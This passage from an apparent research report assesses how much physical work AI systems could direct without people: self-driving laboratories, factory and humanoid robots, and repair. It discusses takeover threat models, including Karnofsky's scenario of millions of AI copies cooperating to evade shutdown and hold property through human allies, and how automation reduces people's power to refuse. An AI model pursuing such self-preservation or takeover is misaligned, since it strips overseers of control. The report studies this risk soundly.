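AI systems might also depend on people only briefly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that people will help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots while AI systems design them and manage the work. Cotra made a similar argument in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. She imagined AIs that beat every human expert at remote work, and thought they could use human labour to build their own actuators. Within a year or two, these might do all the work of making more AIs, including making repairs and supplying raw materials.

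If Cotra is right, the stage when AI needs only a few people would give little extra protection, because it would end almost as soon as anyone recognised it. Lee's view leaves a decade or longer. But Cotra's estimate assumes AIs far more capable than today's, and she calls her uncertainty about how hard the physical part will be "pretty wide".

### AI that controls institutions while people do the work

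The loosest threshold requires no particular level of automation, so people could still be doing physical work such as repairing roads. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the president of the United States, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after such a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it.

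In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could reach this position. He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow people, leaving aside why, and that they cooperate with one another. He also assumes that they are no cleverer than humans. Each can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and their strength comes from their numbers.

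His arithmetic starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on an earlier report by Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level system appears around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing that trained the system could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

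which is about 300 million years. Its owner could instead run about 300 million copies for one year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to pay for more. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and he thinks we would be right to worry about them.

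Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects such a large population of them to find some way to protect itself from shutdown. It would need property where nobody would close down its servers and, eventually, its factories. Human allies could own this property on paper. He also expects that, by default, companies and armed forces will already have put AIs in charge of many robots and vehicles, though he doesn't think the danger depends on this. He calls his account of how AIs might avoid shutdown necessarily speculative, and it is better evidence that they could conceivably secure such a position than that they are likely to.

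Karnofsky's comparison with the world's workforce leaves out physical work, which even three hundred million remote workers couldn't do. The AIs' human allies could be few, since they would provide a safe base rather than run the economy. But the AIs would also need a much larger group of people, whom Karnofsky discusses less, to keep power stations, water supplies and chip plants going. These people needn't be allies, and might simply go to work as usual for a company that had taken its instructions from an AI for years.

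The main uncertainty at this threshold is whether workers would keep working once they understood that an AI had taken over. In principle, tens of millions of them could withhold the labour it needed. But a strike that cut off the AI's electricity would also cut off the strikers' own homes, and they would have to organise it while AIs ran much of the communication and management they relied on. People might also disagree about whether a takeover had happened, particularly if they were still being paid.

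Automation reduces the number of people who could refuse to cooperate. A port that employs 2,000 people depends on most of them turning up. If machines replace all but twenty, whoever runs the port has only twenty people to persuade, pay or replace. The port is still far from self-sufficient, because it needs fuel, parts and those twenty workers, but its staff have lost most of their power to stop it. Automation can therefore weaken protection against losing control to AI long before it weakens protection against extinction.

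The table lists outcomes from the strictest threshold to the loosest. In each successive row, the AI needs less machinery of its own and more cooperation from people.

| Outcome | Physical means required | Threshold to test |
|---|---|---|
| AI survives and grows after human extinction | Mines, power, chip plants, transport and robots that machines can run, repair and replace | Has the whole AI production chain reached adequacy, with no person anywhere in it? |
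| AI stays in control with the help of a small number of people | Nearly the same chain, with people at the points where machines fail | How many people does the chain still need, where are they, and how quickly could others replace them? |
| AI controls institutions while people do most physical work | Data centres, power and communications that opponents can't shut off, and an economy that people keep running | Who could still refuse orders or switch the systems off, and would enough of them do it in time? |

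## Checking how much laboratory work an AI can already direct

Kelly's best examples are experiments, which somebody has to prepare, run and interpret. If laboratories already do much of this work on an AI's instructions, his argument is somewhat weaker, even though no robot can yet repair a power line.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. A coffee machine would work the same way if it tested each espresso, changed the grind and tried again until the coffee was right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea, which is older than chatbots, to two robots called Adam and Eve. By 2009 Adam was choosing and running its own experiments on yeast genes, and by 2015 Eve was doing something similar to look for new drugs.

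### The loop and the people in it

King lists seven steps, which come down to five jobs: choose an experiment, translate it into commands for the machines, run it, measure the result, and update the estimate of what works. Suppose a laboratory wants the strongest glue it can make from ten ingredients. Its software estimates how strong each mixture would be and how far off that estimate might be. It picks some mixtures that look promising and some it knows little about, then turns them into commands such as "put this much of liquid three into that well". A robot dispenses the liquids and an instrument tests the glue. The software then updates its estimates and picks the next mixtures.

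Statisticians call this way of choosing Bayesian optimisation. Some newer laboratories let a language model choose instead, because it can also draw on what chemists have written about glue.

People still have work to do at every stage.

| Job | Software and machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Propose the next batch of experiments | Set the goal and decide which materials and actions to allow |
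| Translate | Turn the batch into commands | Write new methods and fill gaps in vague instructions |
| Carry out | Dispense, mix, heat and move samples | Prepare and load materials, clean up, repair breakdowns |
| Measure | Take readings and record them | Check the instruments and supply reference samples |
| Update | Revise the estimates | Judge whether an odd result is a discovery or a fault |

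Translating laboratory instructions into machine code is hard because the instructions are full of gaps that a trained reader fills without noticing, such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer". *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs faulty instructions, breaks them into standard actions and assigns each group of actions to one of 45 devices or to a person. Its assignments matched those of human experts 74.7% of the time. Where the experts had chosen a machine, 63.3% of the code it wrote passed the checks for that machine. The best scores from general models working without the system were 63.2% and 50.4%, respectively.

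If an experiment had five automated stages, and each passed independently at LabCompiler's rate, all five would pass about one time in ten. Failed code mostly wastes time, because somebody can correct it and try again. Code that passes the checks but runs the wrong experiment is worse. Li and colleagues had two language models grade how faithfully the code carried out the intended experiment, and the average grade was 53.8 out of 100. These tests covered only plans and code, so they don't show how the experiments would have turned out in a real laboratory.

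Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Embodied Science Agents* that when an AI system carries out an experimental plan, a spill or a faulty machine typically ruins the run or forces a person to step in. They attribute this to planning software that can't see the problem and robot-control software that can't reason about it. They also criticize today's systems for not getting more skilful with practice.

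Their own system uses a two-armed robot and ordinary laboratory instruments. They report that it spent 15 rounds searching for the best way to remove dye from wastewater, without human intervention. The share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, which means the treated water contained 98.5% less dye at the end of the search than at the start. That is a good result for one task, but 15 rounds are too few to show how often something would go wrong over a year.

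### A-Lab and its critics

The best-known dispute about self-driving laboratories concerns the last job in the table, making sense of the result. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders to make solid materials predicted by computers. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software used the pattern X-rays made when they passed through the powder to identify what each attempt had produced.

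Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists, examined each product and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The software had failed to distinguish the predicted materials, in which each element has its own fixed places in the crystal, from known compounds in which different elements share places.

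Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defense of the robots, which ran for 17 days. But a system that misreads its results also chooses its next experiments badly. Hundreds of samples wouldn't help an AI that needed a particular material if it couldn't identify the right one.

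Several later projects set goals that an instrument can measure directly, which makes this kind of mistake less likely. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) had software design enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) and test their heat tolerance. It found versions at least 12 °C more stable than the ones it started from. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a review, describes a more recent system by Zhang and colleagues that improved an enzyme used for reading DNA. According to the review, the best version after three autonomous rounds made 37% fewer reading errors than a commercial one.

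### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried the same approach with a general language model. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated cloud laboratory in Boston, which takes orders through software. They wanted to make protein more cheaply using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed trays of tiny reactions, and a program checked that the robots could run them. The robots then mixed, incubated and measured the reactions and sent back the results.

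The laboratory ran 480 trays with 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. (Smith and colleagues give more than 580 trays and 36,000 mixtures for the whole project, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger figures for the six rounds.) The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best result from another research group, published the previous August. The yield was also 27% higher.

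However, the $422 figure comes from tests that staff did by hand in small tubes. In the trays the robots used, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. Smith and colleagues also took the other group's yield from its paper, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gap.

People also did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures for the machines and prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. When repeat tests of the same mixture in the early trays varied by more than 40%, staff changed the stock solutions until the typical variation was 17%. GPT-5 repeatedly requested ingredients that weren't on its list, and staff bought the ones they could find.

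The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had a computer, internet access and the rival group's paper. But Ginkgo's staff had just improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, which together make up more than 90% of the cost. As The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out, this makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. A parallel search by ordinary optimisation software, using the same materials, would have helped to measure GPT-5's contribution.

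Only two of GPT-5's 480 trays had fundamental design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, so no protein formed. But the error rate is low partly because of the checking program. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed.

The project also helps show how much of a laboratory's time goes on waiting for biology. Most trays incubated for 20 hours, so 480 trays would have taken about 400 days one after another, but the laboratory ran many at once. The six rounds had to run in sequence, but they needed only five days of incubation in total, about 3% of the project's six months. The share of time spent waiting for biology was somewhat higher, because making the bacterial extract also meant growing bacteria overnight. Even so, most of the six months went on things that better automation or organisation could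 in principle have shortened.

Kelly's slow cell was therefore not much of an obstacle here, though it would be in a study of ageing.

The result may also be narrower than the number of mixtures suggests, because all 29,527 made the same fluorescent protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them and a second test detected nine. OpenAI lists this as a limit of the work, along with the need for experienced people to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients.

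### A laboratory that can add to its own abilities

A self-driving laboratory built for proteins can't quickly switch to testing glue. Somebody has to choose and connect new instruments, write the software and teach the robot where everything is. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave part of this work to AI agents that use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents start with a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and a way to send commands to each device. They build a digital twin of the room, work out which skills are missing and practise those skills in the twin. If the user approves, they then try the skills on the real equipment.

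In the main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, then moved the tray to a sealer and an optical reader in 19 robotic stages. The reader kept the tray warm and measured it for eight hours. People had mixed the starting solutions by hand and approved the plan.

In another test, a device for stirring small bottles lacked a part to hold them in place after a robot loaded them. The system designed a plastic holder, made it on a 3D printer, picked it up with a robot arm and pressed it into its slot. The arm then put a bottle in the holder, and the device stirred it. Making a missing part is one of the jobs for which a self-driving laboratory normally needs its engineers. However, a plastic holder is about as simple as laboratory hardware gets, and a technician could have done all this in an afternoon.

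The system also took over a chemistry platform that people had already built. In about 90 minutes it made a digital twin and a model of the platform's 28 fluid channels. After some physical trials, it could predict when liquid would arrive at a given point. In twelve tests lasting five to ten minutes each, its predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds.

Bai and colleagues report several difficulties. Having the AI reason about every movement was too slow for the chemistry, so the system saved successful sequences as fixed scripts and used the AI again only when something unexpected happened. Some devices failed without reporting an error. An operator had to help find the right depth for a needle because the cameras couldn't show it. Sometimes the agents disagreed and got stuck in a loop until a person stepped in.

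The more ambitious demonstrations, in which mobile robots carry samples between workstations and between the floors of a building, were only simulated. Bai and colleagues also have not yet measured whether the system saves engineering work overall, which matters most here. If it cuts the time specialists need to add an instrument from a month to three weeks, breadth is nearly as strong a limit as before. If it cuts that time to a day, a laboratory could change its purpose almost as fast as the equipment could arrive.

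### How many there are and how narrow they are

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of self-driving laboratories, or a typical price for one. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Emerald Cloud Lab, whose customers run experiments remotely; a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan; the start-ups Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs; and many others at universities and companies. The US National Science Foundation has also started a $100 million programme to build a national network of cloud laboratories that AI can program. The idea has clearly spread beyond a few pioneers, but it is hard to tell from these examples what share of the world's laboratory work such places could do.

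The evidence about running costs is slightly better. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable items cost an autonomous laboratory more than its staff do. If so, replacing the remaining staff with robots wouldn't make experiments much cheaper, so owners would have less reason to hurry. A laboratory with no staff would also still depend on regular deliveries of these supplies.

King's survey grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, which is a useful way to judge how narrow a system is. At level 3, a system chooses experiments, runs them and learns from them, but people have set the question and the range of possible experiments. A level 4 system comes up with its own smaller questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system decides for itself which problems are important. GPT-5 at Ginkgo fits level 3. The self-building laboratory goes somewhat further because it can extend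 the range of experiments, but people still give it the goal. King thinks that no existing system comes close to the breadth of a first-rate human scientist, and that people still largely decide in advance which instruments, materials and actions a system can use.

The narrowness is partly due to machines from different manufacturers taking different commands. Yang and colleagues give the example of the centrifuge, which spins samples to separate their components. Some models take a speed in revolutions per minute, while others take the force on the sample, and converting between them depends on the rotor. An engineer has to sort out dozens of such details before an AI can use a new machine.

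The limit on how much laboratory work an AI can direct looks like one of the easier ones to remove. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, report that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a standard that would let AI agents find and operate many kinds of device in the same way. However, they warn that connecting an AI to more machines doesn't show that it can use them reliably. For example, a common standard would help an AI start a centrifuge from any manufacturer, but it wouldn't help when a tube breaks inside. After reviewing work published through August 2026, Zhu and Cai concluded that self-driving laboratories had shown "bounded feasibility" but not that they could be left alone in open-ended conditions.

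### AI instructions for untrained people

Forethought and Cotra both imagined that an AI might not need robots for awkward jobs if it could talk untrained people through them. Laboratory work is a demanding test of this idea because it depends so much on experience.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that comes close to such a test. They gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had the internet but no AI. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is about four people against five, so we can learn almost nothing from the gap. They also estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical single task, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

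The trial therefore doesn't settle whether AI helped a little. It does show that AI instruction was a poor substitute for practical laboratory skill in mid-2025, because about 95% of the people who had it still failed to complete the sequence. If the gain on single tasks were real, it could matter more over a whole sequence. In a hypothetical case, someone with a 50% chance of completing each of five independent tasks would complete all five about 3% of the time, and raising each chance to 70% would increase that to about 17%. There was no such rise in the trial, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a smaller one.

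This result is a limited guide to later dates for two reasons. AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025, although better advice may not help much if the difficulty is manual skill. The trial's set-up was also harder than many workplaces, where an employer could give each worker one task and months to practise it, as factories have long done with people who have little training. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a lone novice succeeding with a chatbot than against an AI running a laboratory full of people who have each learned one job.

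### How much protection laboratories still give

Two of the laboratory limits are much weaker in 2026 than when Kelly wrote *Thinkism*. An AI can choose sensible experiments from earlier results, and it can have tens of thousands of them run without a large staff of technicians, provided they are all of a kind that some laboratory is equipped to do. The range of experiments it can direct is still a serious limit, but widening that range depends largely on software and engineering, the work AI companies are most eager to automate, so this limit could weaken quickly. The best measure of that change is how many days of specialist work it takes to add a new method.

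Lab upkeep has changed far less. People still have to prepare solutions, load trays, and clear spills and jams. Better experiment design doesn't reduce this work, and running more experiments adds to it. The waiting time in each experiment hasn't changed either, although it matters only for a plan that needs new results.

If every person disappeared, a laboratory like Ginkgo's would finish the trays already loaded and then stop. Such a laboratory hasn't reached adequacy by Cotra's definition, because people supply everything it uses. To survive without people, an AI would have to find another way to supply every kind of laboratory work it needed, and nothing in these demonstrations suggests that it could do so soon.

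Laboratories give much less protection against an AI that controls institutions while people do the physical work. Ginkgo's staff spent six months preparing materials for experiments that GPT-5 had designed, as part of their job. Technicians at cloud laboratories already run experiments for remote customers. They could refuse to help a misaligned AI, but they would first have to notice a problem with an order that might look like any other. They might also lack the authority or information to refuse.

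## Checking factories, robots and transport

Building a power station involves making steel parts, transporting them and assembling them. Companies have bought machines for such work for decades, so far more of it is automated than laboratory work. The remaining protection against AI power comes from the jobs these machines leave to people, which are easy to overlook when the number of robots is rising.

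### Factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the main count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, including 354,000 in China. A 9% rise adds only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. IFR expects installations to grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

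The IFR defines an industrial robot as a machine that people can reprogram for different jobs and that moves along at least three axes. Its count therefore leaves out a lot of automation. For example, a bottling line that fills thousands of bottles an hour may contain no industrial robots. The count also doesn't show how many robots AI directs. Most robot arms repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance.

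Factories still have far fewer robots than workers. *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, and even there employees outnumber robots by about nine to one.

Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots went into handling parts and tending other machines, and 16% into welding and soldering. People still plan each job, set up the equipment around the robot arm, clear jams and make repairs. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, points out that setup costs several times as much as the arm. Owners can recover that cost when a robot makes the same weld for five years, but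 not when the product changes every week.

Some plants already run with nobody inside. They still need people to install new equipment and repair it.

### Warehouses, roads, mines and ports

Amazon has more than a million robots, according to Binder. They carry goods around its warehouses, using their own sensors to navigate among the staff. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, up 21% from 2024. The true figure is probably higher, because IFR counted only the sales of 238 suppliers and made no estimate for the rest. People still do much of the picking and packing, especially of soft or oddly shaped goods.

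Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten US cities and have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres. Binder says that Waymo expands slowly because it has to map each new city and adapt its software to it. People also have to clean and repair the cars and rescue the ones that get stuck. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that a company whose cars already work would still need time to build factories and get regulators' approval. He expected it to take years before most taxis were driverless.

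Mines suit driverless vehicles better than cities do because a mine's owner controls its roads and can keep pedestrians off them. Driverless haul trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar are increasingly common in mines, though mechanics still service them and change their tyres. Some ports have cranes that stack containers with no operator in the cab, but dockworkers still fasten containers to ships by hand.

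In all these places, machines have taken over the journey, but people still do the work at either end. A lorry that drives itself from a port to a warehouse may remove ten hours of human work and leave one hour of loading, unloading and checking. That saves the owner about 90% of the labour, but an AI trying to manage without people still couldn't get the lorry loaded.

### Humanoid robots

A general-purpose robot could fill these gaps if it could stand where a worker stands and use the same tools. Lee therefore treats humanoid robots as an early warning. If factories automated quickly but hardly anyone bought humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. If humanoids took over more and more jobs in unchanged workplaces, he could imagine robots doing everything after a decade or so.

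Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. For 2025, IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids, meaning those taller than 140 centimetres. Omdia counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000. IFR's height limit probably explains part of the gap, because one of the best-selling models, the Unitree G1, is too short to be included.

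Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 disagree as well. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). All the firms that made a comparison with the first half of 2025 found that shipments had at least tripled. Counterpoint later counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026).

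American companies have made far fewer. By Omdia's count, Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025. Binder notes that Tesla had promised ten thousand for that year and now talks of making a million a year. This is a good reason to rely on deliveries rather than announcements.

Most humanoids don't yet do the work that would keep an economy running. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that research institutes and companies bought many of the robots sold in 2025 to produce training data for AI. Carmakers were testing a few, or at most a few dozen, in each plant. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data production or research. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together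 about 4,000 robots.

Smart Analytics Global reports a different split, with more than 70% going to "industrial and commercial" uses. The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently, since a robot that greets customers in a shop is commercial but makes nothing. Counterpoint's later report supports the reading that industrial use is still limited. It attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and reception desks, and describes factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

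IFR adds that humanoids often need a person to operate them remotely. In those cases the robot does not replace a worker.

### Binder's list of the work that would remain

The counts don't show what share of the necessary work the machines could do. Binder tried to estimate that share for an economy whose only purpose is to build more of itself.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, started with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. In his example, the entry for aluminium smelting might list electricity, ore and machining. Working backwards through such entries shows what an economy must make to produce robots. If robots need aluminium, the economy also needs smelters and power stations to run them.

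For his task breakdown, Binder replaced the human workers in the tables with the robots and computer chips that would do their jobs, and left today's production methods unchanged. The resulting economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers. It has no waiters, babysitters or lawyers, because they aren't needed to build robots, and no scientific research, because it only makes more of what people already know how to make.

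Binder then looked up the remaining occupations in O*NET, a US database that lists the activities in each job. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to do them. The last three shares in the table are his figure for all manual work, 33%, multiplied by the portion he assigns to each setting.

| Kind of work | Share of the total | What would replace the person |
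|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without people, or possible from a computer | More than half | AI software |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% | Sensors, and an AI connected to the controls |
| Looking, measuring and judging | 8% | Fixed instruments, or a drone that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled robots |
| Manual work outdoors | About 11% | Tough mobile machines, many of which nobody sells yet |
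| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Bodies that can reach and handle what people can |

Binder's main finding is that much less of heavy industry depends on skilled manual work than one might expect. A large part of a plant's work is paperwork, record-keeping and coordination. He thinks an AGI, by which he means an AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely, could do that part without a body.

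However, the percentages look more precise than they are. The worker counts for each occupation come from statistics, but someone has to judge whether "inspect the pipework" means reading a camera image or crawling under a boiler. Binder says his three settings for manual work are approximate, because factory workers also repair machines and repairers do a lot of routine servicing. For construction, he says the rigorous method would be to grade every task by how close machines are to doing it, and that he hasn't done so. Instead, he judges that machines could do the work because it is coarse and heavy.

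The shares also don't translate directly into jobs. Suppose an electrician spends half the day on diagrams, orders and reports, and the other half pulling cable. An AI could take over the desk work, but each site would still need an electrician. Five electricians might then do the work of ten, as long as the sites are close enough to travel between.

Binder guesses that if people had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few per cent of tasks. He doesn't think this would matter much for growth. If people must still do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. This is a good answer for an economy with plenty of willing workers, but it doesn't help an AI that has lost their cooperation, because nobody would do the twentieth task.

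### Whether robots need hands like ours

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Developers train robots largely on video and recorded movements, which contain almost none of the information those sensors provide, such as how it feels when a nut catches the thread.

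Binder agrees that no robot matches the human hand, but he doubts that most work requires a hand that good. He suggests counting the tasks you could still do in mittens. You could do most of them, but slowly. People with numb fingertips fumble and grip too hard, yet they can lift a full glass without spilling it by watching what they do. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable.

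The hook is Binder's best example because it has almost no sense of touch. But a person with a hook also has a human brain and the rest of a human body, including an arm and shoulder that feel how hard the cable is pulling. Binder assumes AGI, which gives the robot the equivalent of the brain but not the body. The example therefore shows only that simple fingers can be enough for many jobs when the rest of the system is very good, not that simple robots are enough.

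Machines can also avoid some of the need for dexterity. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill that is bolted to its arm. Automatic screwdrivers already detect a badly started screw from the resistance, and other machines wrap tape or join wires, although a person usually still feeds in the parts. New equipment could have connectors that slide together along guide pins, so nobody has to line them up by touch.

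The hardest jobs to automate involve floppy materials or work out of sight. Workers assemble the wiring bundles for cars almost entirely by hand, because the wires don't hold a shape and nearly every bundle is different. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but no machine lays out a whole bundle. Binder also expects robots to have trouble with connectors behind panels and bolts inside cabinets, where a repairer has to feel for the right place. He would replace some of this equipment when it failed and design the next version for robots to work on.

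That works better for a new factory than for existing infrastructure. Most power stations, water pumps and telephone exchanges are already built, and their designers assumed that people would maintain them by hand. An AI that inherited them would face Brooks's problem where a failure could harm it most.

### Whether robots last long enough

Lee shares Brooks's doubts about robot hands, but he told Cotra that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. His view on dexterity is therefore close to Binder's. He worries more about robots wearing out than about their dexterity.

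His example is a robot that works for a week and then goes back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has failed. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions and heals many of its own injuries. Lee suspects that reliability and repair also explain why Starship's delivery robots spread so slowly. He wasn't sure of the exact causes, but he suggested a mix of the engineering needed to make the robots easier to repair, the cost of maintenance workers, and thin profits.

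Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced someone who costs $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, since $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of that person's time, but it leaves out repairs. Lee's robot would do about $5,000 worth of work in the week before its elbow failed. The owner would still make a profit if a new motor cost $500 and took an hour to fit, but would probably go back to hiring people if the robot had to spend a month at the factory.

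The number of people a robot workforce needs also depends on how often the robots break down. Suppose each repair takes a technician one day, and technicians work five days a week for fifty weeks a year. If a million robots each fail once a week, they need 200,000 technicians. If they each fail once a year, they need 4,000. Both figures ignore spare parts. Reliability could change an AI's dependence on people fiftyfold, even if the number of robots and the quality of their hands stayed the same. Robots that could repair each other would remove the need for technicians, but Binder finds repair the hardest work to automate.

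Software can be unreliable as well. Lee recalled that Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A machine that meets a thousand situations a day makes ten mistakes a day at 99% and one every ten days at 99.99%. Binder thinks 99.9% is good enough in factories if an AI can notice and handle the remaining cases. They may both be right, because an AI has time to work out why a bracket was dropped, but often not to correct a car's mistake in moving traffic.

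Fleet figures don't settle the dispute about durability, because a shipped robot counts as one robot whether it works for ten years or sits mostly unused. The average time between repairs and the number of technicians per hundred robots would be better tests of Lee's objection than shipment counts.

### Better control or more bodies

If Cotra is right that humanoid robots mainly lack intelligence, as she believes self-driving cars did, robots already in use could become much more capable through a software update. If their bodies are inadequate, somebody must design and build better ones, which takes time that an AI can't save by thinking.

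Remote control offers a way to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. If a robot can do a task when a person operates it, its body is capable of that task. Binder notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. More recently, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used a humanoid robot called NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry.

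These demonstrations support Cotra's view for light work. They may understate what the robots' bodies can do, because operating a robot through a headset is awkward. But they show little about heavy work, since none of the robots digs a trench or frees a rusted bolt. Short videos also can't show how long a robot lasts. Binder concludes that the robots lack strength because of what manufacturers have chosen to sell for homes. That seems plausible, because industrial arms can lift more than two tonnes, although a heavy arm on a concrete floor doesn't have to balance or carry its own battery.

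A set of challenges from 2025 provides better evidence that control can improve quickly. Benjie Holson, who had worked on robotics at Google for eight years, published a list of manual tasks that he thought robots couldn't yet do by themselves. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, without needing better robot hands. Holson then published a harder list, which remains undone, so the experiment hasn't yet shown where simple grippers stop being enough.

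Even perfect control would affect some of today's machines much more than others. There would still be a severe shortage of humanoids. Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 of them. If they all worked day and night as well as people, they would replace about 230,000 people on 40-hour weeks. IFR's figures imply that manufacturing alone employs more than 300 million.

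The 5 million industrial robots are a more important case. An AI that could adjust their movements as they worked, instead of relying on months of programming, could switch them to new products and recover from mistakes without an engineer. Many of the arms would need cameras or new grippers first, but these are much quicker to make than arms. This would matter most for factory work, because even with better software, an arm bolted to a factory floor can't repair a power line outside.

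Robots for outdoor work are scarce because the software to control them has been lacking. Binder explains that no general-purpose construction robot is on sale because, without software able to run it, the machine would stand idle. The same is true of strong, durable repair robots. Cotra may therefore be right that intelligence is the underlying problem, but even once better software made these robots worth building, people would still have to wait for them to be built.

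How long that wait lasts depends on what companies have bought by then for other reasons. Agibot, the largest humanoid maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots working at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. Those robots would be little use to an AI maintaining a power station. But manufacturers are learning to mass-produce motors, joints and batteries by making them, and the next owner of their factories may use them to build stronger robots. If AGI arrived in 2026, there would be only a few tens of thousands of humanoids, many of them entertaining visitors or producing training data, but Binder thinks that millions of robots could already be at work if it arrived in 2036.

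## Checking chips, power and materials

Robots need computer chips, and so does any AI that directs them. Making advanced chips takes some of the most specialised equipment there is, and much of it comes from very few suppliers. Chipmaking may therefore be the slowest part of the economy for an AI to take over if it is to manage without people.

### From quartz to a working data centre

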